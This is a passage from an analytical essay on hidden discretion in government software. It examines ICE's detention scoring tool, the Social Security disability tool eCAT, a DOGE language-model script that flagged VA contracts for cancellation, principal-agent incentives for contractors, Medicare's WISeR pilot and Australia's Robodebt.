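In 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports migrants, introduced software to help decide whom to hold. The software gave each person one score for danger to the public and another for risk of flight. It then recommended release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. Whatever it recommended, a supervisor made the final decision.

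For *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) obtained the scoring rules and about 455,000 decisions through freedom of information requests. They counted nineteen changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, and some of the most powerful look minor. At first a person needed 12 points to count as a high danger to the public, but from January 2014 only 9. That change moved someone with 10 points for danger and 1 for flight risk from "supervisor to determine" to "detain without bond".

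In February 2015 ICE began giving 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered without authorisation since January 2014. Deductions for family, a stable address, military service and property could remove at most 5 points. The threshold for high risk was 9, so no combination of ties could bring a recent entrant below it. From then on, the tool never recommended bond for anyone.

The 2015 changes followed the Obama administration's published enforcement priorities, but the 2014 changes were shaped partly by officers' existing decisions. ICE judged the tool by how often supervisors overrode it, and according to a memo, the new scoring would bring recommendations closer to the decisions officers were already making. Discretion had moved from caseworkers to designers, as Bovens and Zouridis describe, but the designers used it to reproduce the caseworkers' decisions.

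Early in his first term, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". *Executive Order RCA/ATP Analysis*, a set of ICE slides dated 1 June 2017, records that an internal unit had worked out what changes the president's orders required to the agency's risk assessment tool. On 5 June, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. It also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

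In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) measured the effect by comparing decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

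The sudden drop is good evidence that changing the software changed what happened to people. Hausman cannot separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of changes made to the flight-risk scores at the same time. Koulish and Evans report a longer trend, with detention without bond rising from 73% of decisions to 92% between 2012 and 2016, but it is harder to interpret because the kinds of people ICE arrested also changed.

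Koulish and Evans think officers brought about the 2017 change. For people who posed a low danger to the public, supervisors' overrides rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then fell quickly once the tool stopped recommending release. The timing fits their explanation, but it also fits the executive order, the reason given in the slides. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, gave the same reason when Reuters made the change public, according to the ABA Journal. The title of Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* attributes the change to border agents, but it was made at headquarters.

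The programmers seem to have had little discretion in this case. The president's order set a direction without specifying a design. ICE could, for example, have issued a written instruction to release fewer people, but officials at headquarters chose to change the software.

### The disability claims tool

The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, restricts how examiners reason about a disability claim but not what they decide. The data scientist Eli Talbert explains in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that examiners must use eCAT when they first decide a claim. The tool takes them through a five-step test set by regulation and produces the written explanation that judges later review.

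With version 9.0, the agency stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. These rules help examiners decide whether someone is disabled, based on the person's age, education, experience and remaining capacity for work. The agency announced the block in a message to staff and did not amend the regulation.

Talbert believes the agency changed how the legal standard works in practice, and he proposes that some such changes go through public rulemaking. But the word "inadvertently" suggests that examiners may have been making an error when they settled those claims under Rule 204.00. If the regulation never allowed this, the block took away no discretion. If it sometimes did, whoever configured the software removed a lawful option from every examiner at once.

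Talbert does not analyse the rule closely enough to settle this, and he gives no figures on whether the block changed who received benefits. His point about the record is stronger. A judge sees only the explanation that eCAT produced, which does not show any reasoning the examiner might have used if the software had not blocked it.

### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, started work there for DOGE on 17 March and finished the first version of a script the next day, according to ProPublica (2025). The script used a language model to check whether each contract was "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, and it flagged more than 2,000.

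In the first of the script's two passes, the model extracted facts such as the contract's number and total value. It often got the value wrong, listing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases, and Lavingia said VA staff later fixed the errors.

In the second pass, the model decided whether the contract was munchable. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, and that part of a government contract contains little detail about the work. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. In one case the model found none of the required facts but still classified the contract as administrative services and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

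The prompt exempted "direct patient care" and gave some detail on what that covered. But ProPublica's analysis shows that it did not define "core medical/benefits", a "necessary consultant" or DEI. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable, with nothing to compare them with. It flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work themselves, although the department had a hiring freeze. When a prompt leaves a term undefined, the model still applies some meaning, quite possibly one that no person chose.

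The prompt also contained corrections based on mistakes in earlier runs. ProPublica found that all of them addressed cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If testers correct only missed cancellations, each revision tends to lengthen the list and leave wrongly flagged contracts on it. Choosing which mistakes to correct was an exercise of discretion, since a review can just as well look for contracts that an earlier run wrongly flagged.

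Lavingia says he never meant the list to be final. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and said no contract ended without human review. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times.

Little is known about those reviews. VA employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract DOGE picked out, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Later reviews may have been more careful.

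The number of cancellations also doesn't show how much the script mattered. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on Lavingia's list. If officials had picked 600 of the 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000. Two dozen is not far above 16, but the true number may be higher, because the VA would not release the details that Democrats in Congress had asked for.

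### Whether the managers decide after all

The strongest objection to premise 2 is that programmers follow instructions, while managers and ministers decide. Zouridis and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that formal power has not moved because a minister or senior manager must still approve any new application or link between systems that a developer proposes. The detention tool also supports the objection, since the change began with a president's order and went through headquarters, as does the fact that Lavingia had no power to cancel anything.

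Approving a system is different from making the choices in it, because managers can reject only what they know about. A manager who approves new benefits software will not consider how it treats blank answers unless somebody raises the question. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority. A ranked list also influences the people who review it. VA staff who received 2,000 contracts marked for cancellation probably examined those most closely, and may never have reached a wasteful contract further down.

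Managers count as implementers too, so premise 2 still holds even if officials at ICE headquarters made the choice and the coders only carried it out. The objection would refute premise 2 only if legislators or elected leaders usually decided such details themselves. It does show that the popular version of the argument is wrong to treat the programmer as the hidden policymaker.

| Case | Who chose | Who could have overruled them | Who knew |
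|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's benefits software | State programmers, mostly by mistake | State officials; caseworkers in single cases | Caseworkers and officials as errors surfaced; newspaper readers from 2005 |
| Detention tool | ICE headquarters, acting on a presidential order | Homeland Security's leaders; supervisors in single cases | ICE staff; the public once Reuters reported it |
| eCAT | Unnamed staff at the Social Security Administration | The agency's leaders, but not examiners | Examiners, from the message; not a judge who saw only the explanation |
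| "Munchable" script | Lavingia and DOGE colleagues | VA contracting experts and senior staff | Readers of the published code, though not who made the final cuts |

The last entry in the table needs some explanation, because outsiders could read the script's instructions without knowing what the VA did with the AI's answers. Lavingia posted a version of the script online in late March 2025, and he says Elon Musk, who ran DOGE, approved. Contractors found it and wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. But according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the VA had not disclosed that AI was helping to select contracts (*How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, 2025). Reporters got the results from a leak.

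The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, because teams and organisations build software together.

People usually blame someone who caused a harm, knew or should have known about it, and could have prevented it. In these systems, different people often meet different conditions. Colorado's programmers wrote the rule that hurt cancer patients, apparently without knowing it was unlawful. The officials who later knew about it had not written it. Lavingia knew his list was unreliable but could not cancel a contract, and the people who could may not have known how he made the list.

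Responsibility is sometimes less divided. Officials at ICE headquarters changed the detention tool, knew what the change would do and could have reversed it.

Thompson thought that people remained responsible for their part in a decision even when many others were involved. He preferred to ask what each person had contributed, and argued against both putting all the blame on the official at the top and spreading it over the whole organisation. On that view, Lavingia and his colleagues should explain why they corrected the prompt in only one direction, and whoever cancelled a contract should explain what they read before cancelling it.

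## Why implementers' interests can differ from the public's

According to Premise 3, implementers often gain more from one lawful option than from another, and that option is not always the one that serves the public. For example, a wish to report large savings could explain why the corrections to the VA script went in only one direction.

In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins describes representative government as a chain of principals and agents that runs from citizens to policymakers to agencies. McCubbins points out that rewards and punishments do not work on an algorithm but can work on the people who create it.

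An incentive does harm only if the implementer has discretion and the option that suits her is worse for the goal. For example, a programmer in a hurry does no harm by picking the quicker of two equally good designs.

### Eight incentives

| Incentive | Acts mainly on | A choice it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and contract terms | Contractors | How readily to refuse, if the contract rewards savings |
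| Budget targets | Managers | Where to put a cut-off |
| Promotion | Managers, ambitious programmers | Whether to launch a new system or repair the old one |
| Deadlines | Programmers, contractors | Which exceptions to leave out |
| Avoidance of blame | Managers | Whether to guard more against wrongful grants or wrongful refusals |
| Technical convenience | Programmers | Which proxy to use |
| Professional pride | Programmers, analysts | Whether to build a complex model where a points table would do |
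| Political conviction | Managers, political appointees | Which way to settle doubtful cases |

Several of these incentives usually act together. A minister sets a savings target, a manager turns it into a deadline, and the deadline is written into a contractor's agreement. A programmer at the contractor may then respond to a political aim without sharing it or knowing about it. Savings targets were part of the background to Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts, and to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

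Fear of blame can lead managers to prefer either strict or lenient rules. A manager whose agency pays a fraudster may have to explain it to a newspaper, while an eligible person who is refused may give up, so the manager has a reason to prefer strict rules. After a scandal about wrongful refusals, her successor has a reason to prefer lenient ones.

### Paying for what can be counted

Economists used to be puzzled that so many jobs pay a fixed wage, because their models implied that employers should reward results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained this with a model in which the worker has more than one task. Its best-known example is a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores. The bonus may make her work harder, but it also gives her a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests do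 not measure.

The same argument applies to a programmer in a hypothetical benefits office. She divides her week between coding new rules, which her manager can count, and checking exceptions, which nobody can measure. The tasks are equally tiring, and she likes the job enough to work 40 hours for a fixed wage. Suppose the value of her week is the hours spent on rules multiplied by the hours spent on exceptions, so her work is worthless if she spends no time on one of them.

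1. On a fixed wage, she gains nothing by favouring one task, so she is willing to split her time equally, as her manager asks. The value is 20 × 20 = 400.
2. The manager then adds a bonus for coding rules. An hour on rules now earns more than an hour on exceptions and is no more tiring.
3. She moves all her time to rules. The bonus may even persuade her to work 50 hours, but the value is 50 × 0 = 0.

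Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if an essential task is impossible to measure and competes for the same time as a measurable one, the best contract includes no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

Most people would not abandon half their job, so the model also covers milder cases. Let *B*₁ be the value of one more hour on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* the hours that the worker takes from the second task for each hour she adds to the first. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best bonus per hour is

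*B*₁ − *dB*₂.

If an hour on rules is worth $100, an hour on exceptions is worth $150, and *d* is 0.5, the best bonus is $25. If *d* is 0.8, the formula gives −$20, so the manager should pay no bonus, even though she can count the rules perfectly and wants more of them.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from private business. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. In their model, a franchisee can have strong incentives to sell because he also owns the business's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it. A software contractor likewise has a reason to maintain software it owns, but owning the software gives it no stake in whether a refused household was eligible. The model predicts that an independent contractor will spend no time on unrewarded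 work that benefits only the client.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, reach a similar conclusion about cost-cutting. They assume that no contract can specify everything that matters about a service. Suppose a contractor can save $50,000 by cutting back its document checks, and planning the change takes $20,000 worth of effort. The change harms applicants by $40,000 but doesn't break the contract. The contractor gains $30,000, but society as a whole loses $10,000.

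A government employee with an idea for cutting costs would need approval and would keep only part of the saving, so he has less reason than a contractor to pursue it. He also has less reason to improve quality. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that contractors will generally be cheaper, but that the quality of their work may be better or worse.

An agency that cannot reward careful work can still restrict what employees may do instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why employers give a bureaucrat on a fixed wage less freedom during office hours than a salesperson on commission. An agency could similarly pay programmers a salary and forbid them to settle open legal questions without a written decision from someone else.

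### Who decides when a manager signs

Implementers' incentives matter more when managers don't examine every choice before approving a system. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why managers often approve designs they have not examined. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In one model, a subordinate investigates the options and recommends one. He may prefer an option because it helps his career or takes less effort. His superior can investigate too, but this takes time. If she learns enough, she picks the option she likes best. Otherwise, she approves his recommendation, because she would probably do worse by guessing.

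Suppose a manager has a 10% chance of understanding the options for a new benefits system, and the programmer has a 90% chance. The manager makes the real choice 10% of the time. The programmer makes it when only the programmer understands the options, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the manager still signs off. In the other 9% of cases, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

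A manager who accepts the programmer's favourite design is behaving sensibly as long as it is better for her than no design. She is likely to learn less about the possible designs when she supervises more people or has less time, so a deadline can transfer real authority to a programmer without anyone announcing it. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's does better by keeping what he knows to himself, since she might use it to overrule him.

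Closer supervision also gives a programmer less reason to study the options if he expects his manager to overrule him. If the manager's chance of understanding them rises to 50% and the programmer's falls to 60%, there is a 20% chance that neither does and nothing goes ahead. Aghion and Tirole conclude that organisations do best when superiors are somewhat overloaded, because this reassures subordinates that their work will count. But the superior in their model is choosing a profitable project. A manager who approves benefits software suffers little if it wrongly refuses people, so she may well check it less than the public would want.

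### A fee for each refusal

Suppose an agency pays a contractor a fee *F* for each request it refuses and nothing for each one it approves. If the contractor refuses a valid request, there is a probability *r* that somebody reverses the decision. The contractor then loses the fee and pays a penalty *K*. On average, a wrongful refusal earns it

(1 − *r*)*F* − *rK*.

Refusing valid requests therefore pays unless

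*K* > *F*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a fee of $200 and *r* = 0.1, the penalty must exceed $1,800, or nine times the fee. That threshold falls to $800 if *r* is 0.2 and rises to $3,800 if *r* is 0.05.

A refusal is reversed only if the person appeals and wins, so *r* is the share of wrongful refusals that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. American health insurance gives some idea of realistic values. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that patients or doctors submitted to private insurers after treatment. The table's last column applies the invented $200 fee to their figures.

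| Programme | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | *r* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans), 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.28% | $1,955 |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.84% | about $10,700 |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.31% | 34% | 0.105% | about $190,000 |

These penalties are probably too high, because the figures cover all denials, including many correct ones, and people with valid requests are presumably more likely to appeal and win. The insurers also do not earn a fee for each refusal. Medicare's WISeR programme is a closer real case, because it ties contractors' pay to the spending they avert. Still, the table shows that a penalty large enough for one programme could be far too small for another.

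A government can raise *r* without changing the fee. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Telling the rest about this right might lead more people to appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest of these plans reversed 67% of the standard denials that people appealed in 2025. The figure for the Marketplace, which has no such automatic review, was 43%. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes plans check their denials more closely.

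The cost of reading files makes the problem worse. Suppose 60 out of every 100 requests are valid, and it costs $30 to read one properly. With *r* = 0.1 and a penalty of $1,800, the contractor breaks even on wrongful refusals, but it can save $3,000 by refusing all 100 requests unread. Six of the 60 wrongful refusals would be reversed, so the penalty for each reversal would have to rise by $500, to $2,300, to cancel that saving.

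The agency could instead pay a flat $80 for each decision, which costs it the same $8,000 per 100 requests if the contractor decides them all correctly. The contractor then has no reason to refuse a request it knows to be valid, and even a small penalty for reversals will discourage it from doing so. But it can still save $3,000 by not reading the requests, and its safest course is then to approve them all, because nobody appeals an approval. The agency therefore still has to pay for checks. If it rechecks 5% of approvals, it will catch about two of the 40 wrongful ones, so the fine for each one caught must exceed $1,500 to make not reading unprofitable.

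### Motives that pull the other way

The contractor in this calculation cares only about money. Suppose *r* is 0.1, the penalty is $1,000, and the contractor's reviewer also has a conscience. A wrongful refusal earns $80 on average, so a reviewer who would give up more than $80 to avoid wronging someone will approve the request. Economists now take such motives seriously. *Solving Agency Problems*, a background paper for the 2014 World Development Report, reviews models in which people respond to social norms, a sense of identity or the value of the work itself.

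Public service motivation is the desire to serve the public and improve society's well-being. Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster varied the order of questions in a survey of more than 5,000 Chilean central government employees (*The Causal Effect of Public Service Motivation on Ethical Behaviour*). Employees who had just answered questions about this motivation were more willing to report ethical problems to management. This is good evidence that reminding officials of their public service motivation can change what they say they would do.

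Evidence about how people with public service motivation behave is less encouraging. Schott and Bouwman (2023), in *Does public service motivation truly predict dishonesty?*, had 576 workers play a dice game for money. Workers with more public service motivation did not behave more honestly, whether they worked in the public or private sector. *Public service motivation and ethical behavior* reports three experiments that also failed to confirm a link, although it notes that the samples or a weak prompt might explain this. A dice game has no victim the player can picture, so people may cheat more in it than they would if somebody could lose a home, but a programmer deciding how to treat blank answers may not picture a victim either.

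Dedication can make things worse if it becomes loyalty to the organisation. *The Double Edge of Public Service Motivation* (2026) examines how the same motive can both restrain and encourage misconduct that benefits one's employer. A benefits official, for example, may believe that strict rules protect the programme from its critics. Professional norms surely restrain people, but they work best when people can see that a choice will hurt someone, and hidden discretion makes that harder to see.

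Some incentives also serve the public. The refusal fee rewards correct refusals, which taxpayers want, as well as wrongful ones. A contractor that hopes to renew its contract may avoid errors that would embarrass the agency. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who is rewarded enough for the superior's preferred outcome always recommends it. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that implementers' interests generally oppose the public's. The argument requires only that they conflict over some important choices, which an overseer has to identify.

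The problem is harder to solve when elected officials want the conflict hidden. A minister who promised to protect a benefit may be glad if a cut-off in the software quietly reduces it, and may prefer not to ask how the software works. A contractor who goes along with this is serving the minister faithfully, but the minister has failed the voters. Better contracts cannot solve this, because the minister's own department writes them. Such cases strengthen the argument for oversight by people who do not answer to the minister, but weaken any version of the argument that blames only the implementers.

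### Telling an incentive from incompetence

A wrongful refusal looks the same whether greed or carelessness caused it, but the direction of a system's errors can be a clue. Colorado's faulty rules hurt some applicants and helped others, as one would expect if the programmers were confused. If errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least nine of ten errors would save the agency money is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

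That calculation can mislead, because one misread law can produce ten faulty rules. Errors that hurt people are also discovered more often, since people complain about refusals but seldom about overpayments. An investigator should therefore draw a random sample of decisions, including approvals, instead of relying on complaints. KFF notes that a high rate of reversals on appeal could mean either that the insurer was wrong to refuse or that the first request lacked the right documents.

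A change in the incentive is more informative. If wrongful refusals rise when a refusal fee begins and fall when it ends, while the staff and software rules stay the same, incompetence is a poor explanation. Comparing one firm across programmes is weaker evidence, because the patients and the treatments that need approval also differ. In 2025, according to KFF, UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 11% in Medicaid plans and 21% in the Marketplace.

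Investigators can also look at how a team responds when it learns of its mistakes. If the team was merely careless, it should fix errors that save money about as quickly as similarly difficult errors that cost money. Fixing only the errors that cost money suggests a motive, which the team's emails, bonus terms and rejected designs may reveal.

The investigator must also find out whose incentive it was. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who benefits from decisions, how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and whom outsiders try to win over. Counting overrulings can understate disagreement, because people stop proposing what they expect to be rejected. As an example of the last sign, the contractors who found Lavingia's script wrote to him, though he had no formal power to save their contracts.

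## Evidence from contractors' pay and savings targets

The American government now pays private companies on terms close to the refusal fee described earlier. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed permission before treating a patient, but in these states they must now request it for 13 kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain, or accept a review before Medicare pays. Six companies, one for each state, review the requests with the help of AI and earn a share of the spending they avert.

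Public managers can have a similar incentive even when they earn no fee, if a budget already counts the savings a new system is supposed to produce. Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are the best-documented examples.

### How WISeR pays

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the pilot, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the payment rule. For each refusal that qualifies, a company receives roughly

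benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment.

The benchmark is average Medicare spending on that treatment in that region. The discount and the payment rate determine the company's share, and the quality adjustment reflects how accurate and punctual its decisions are. CMS's document gives no percentages, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said in a statement quoted by Courthouse News that the companies' share is up to 20% of the savings.

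A company gets only one payment per patient for refusing a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request. It gets nothing if it approves the request on resubmission or if the refusal is overturned on appeal, and CMS can take back money it has already paid. When a doctor treats the patient first and sends in the claim afterwards, the company reviews the claim, and its payment for a refusal is based on what Medicare would have spent.

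Medicare's ordinary claims contractors have no such stake. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, notes that CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

Taking back a fee is a weak deterrent. A company that earns $200 for a refusal and loses it on appeal ends up about where it would have been if it had approved the request, apart from its processing costs. In the earlier calculation, the penalty *K* for a single reversal is close to zero, so a wrongful refusal is profitable whenever it has a reasonable chance of not being overturned.

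The quality adjustment is meant to supply the missing penalty, but it cuts payments by only 5–10% for low scores, according to CMS's reporting guide, which EFF obtained through a lawsuit. Suppose a company earns $200,000 from 1,000 refusals at $200 each. A 10% cut would reduce that to $180,000. But if the carelessness that lowered its score also produced 112 extra refusals that nobody overturned, the company would earn $200,160 after the cut, slightly more than if it had been careful. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot, which is a much bigger threat if the company believes CMS would do it.

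Resubmission is a better safeguard than appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each review. However, the company forfeits its fee if it reverses its first decision, so it has a financial reason to stand by that decision.

According to GAO, when the company refuses to approve a treatment, Medicare denies the claim for it, and the doctor or patient can then appeal the denial. A patient who goes without the treatment has no denied claim to appeal, and the company keeps its fee.

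### The agency's case

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician must review every refusal and that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed. CMS also audits decisions. It excludes emergency treatment and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed, and it plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

There is certainly waste to find, so a programme that does its job will refuse some requests. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare spending on skin substitutes, used to treat wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

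The clinician requirement's effectiveness depends on how well clinicians review the AI's recommendations. The American Hospital Association argued in its comments on the plan that medical review of AI recommendations is often little more than box-ticking. It asked CMS to record how long clinicians spend on each refusal the AI proposes and how many of those proposals they overturn. Those records would be informative because the clinicians work for the company that earns the fee. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, by contrast, stresses that its AI can approve a request but cannot refuse one.

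Unchanged coverage rules also leave room for discretion. A rule can require evidence that a treatment is necessary but let the reviewer decide whether a particular file contains enough. GAO concluded that the new process could affect decisions on claims. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that, according to GAO's decision, the notice that launched WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

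### The first months

Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October, and Hanson describes them.

| Company | State | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; said it had fixed most causes |
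| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working at an extended deadline | None in the released records |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
| Virtix | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |

Companies were supposed to answer requests within three days, but one request waited 83 days, according to EFF. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, cited by Hanson, approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a former mailman whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request.

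A rushed launch explains these delays better than the fee does. A company earns nothing while a request sits unanswered, and lateness lowers its quality score. CMS announced the companies on 6 November 2025, only two months before doctors began sending requests. Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software would not be ready and said it would approve every request automatically in the meantime. EFF published the warning as evidence of chaos, but it is also evidence against greed as the cause of Innovaccer's troubles, since automatic approvals earn no fees.

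Some companies' response times improved. Virtix reports that its average fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. CMS nevertheless required a corrective action plan from the company for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

Refusals are more suspicious than delays because, unlike delays, they earn the contractor money. EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. The chief executive of Humata, the Oklahoma contractor, told KFF Health News that 88% of requests get an immediate yes when the clinical data support approval. That figure excludes requests whose data Humata judges not to support approval, so it is not an approval rate.

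The total number of refusals is uncertain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months, while *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 for two companies, based on the same release. The two sources may be counting different things, such as requests and resubmissions.

Factors other than the fee could also explain Virtix's refusals. Its reviewers may read the coverage rules strictly, or doctors in Washington may have sent incomplete files while they learned the new process. Virtix says it usually refuses because the documents do not fully show that the patient meets the criteria. That could be an honest reason in every case, but a missing document does not mean the treatment was unnecessary.

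Some refusals look like plain mistakes. A radiologist in Tulsa told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer cited numbness as the reason for refusing surgery. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and got a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI made up the details. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such errors.

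### The fall in treatment

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that they used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records, to count treatments each month among traditional Medicare patients. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it.

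The table combines their estimates with the raw changes that Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, took from the paper.

| Treatments | Raw change, pilot states | Raw change, elsewhere | Estimated effect | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% | −21% | −9% |
| Other treatments in WISeR | −22% | −4% | −20% | −21% | −18% |
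| Treatments planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% | Not significant | – | – |

Most of the estimated effect on injections comes from a rise in other states that did not happen in the pilot states. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that injections would have risen in the pilot states too without WISeR. The last row makes that assumption more believable, because treatments not subject to the new reviews changed fairly similarly in both groups of states. The comparison is good evidence that the reviews reduced treatment.

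The fall in treatments does not show whether the lost treatments were wasteful, as Neprash herself emphasises. In a hypothetical state, doctors give 100 injections, 20 of them unnecessary, and the total then falls to 85. If reviewers stopped 15 of the unnecessary injections, all 80 patients who needed one still got it. If paperwork instead deterred 15% of patients regardless of need, it stopped 3 unnecessary injections and 12 necessary ones.

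Some of the missing treatments may only have been late. An injection delayed from March to May lowers the first quarter's count and raises the second's, which fits the pattern in the table. The University of Minnesota suggests that the companies might also have fixed early problems, or that doctors might have learned what the reviewers wanted. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes Barnett's worry that the extra work may change little about who gets care.

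Independent clinicians could distinguish wasteful requests from necessary ones by reviewing a random sample of those refused or abandoned, without knowing what the company had decided. Researchers could also track what happened to the patients. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive treatment before the approval arrived.

The study also does not isolate the effect of pay, because it compares states that have both the reviews and the fee with states that have neither. Prior approval could reduce treatment even if the reviewers earned a flat salary. CMS could test the effect of the fee by paying its ordinary contractors the cost of the work to review the same treatments in a few similar states.

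WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In April CMS postponed two treatments it had planned to include. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes a party-line split. According to Hanson, the stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December. That gives opponents another chance to stop the pilot.

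### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. In its 2015 budget, the government expected a package of measures centred on the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department needed to find a great many debts to meet that figure, and checking each one by hand would have taken too many staff.

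Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Unless the person supplied evidence such as old payslips, the department averaged the earnings over the period and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Her average earnings over the year are $800 a fortnight, which would entitle her to

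500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = $150.

The system concludes that she received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $4,550. She owes nothing. (The rates are invented, but the method is the one the department used.)

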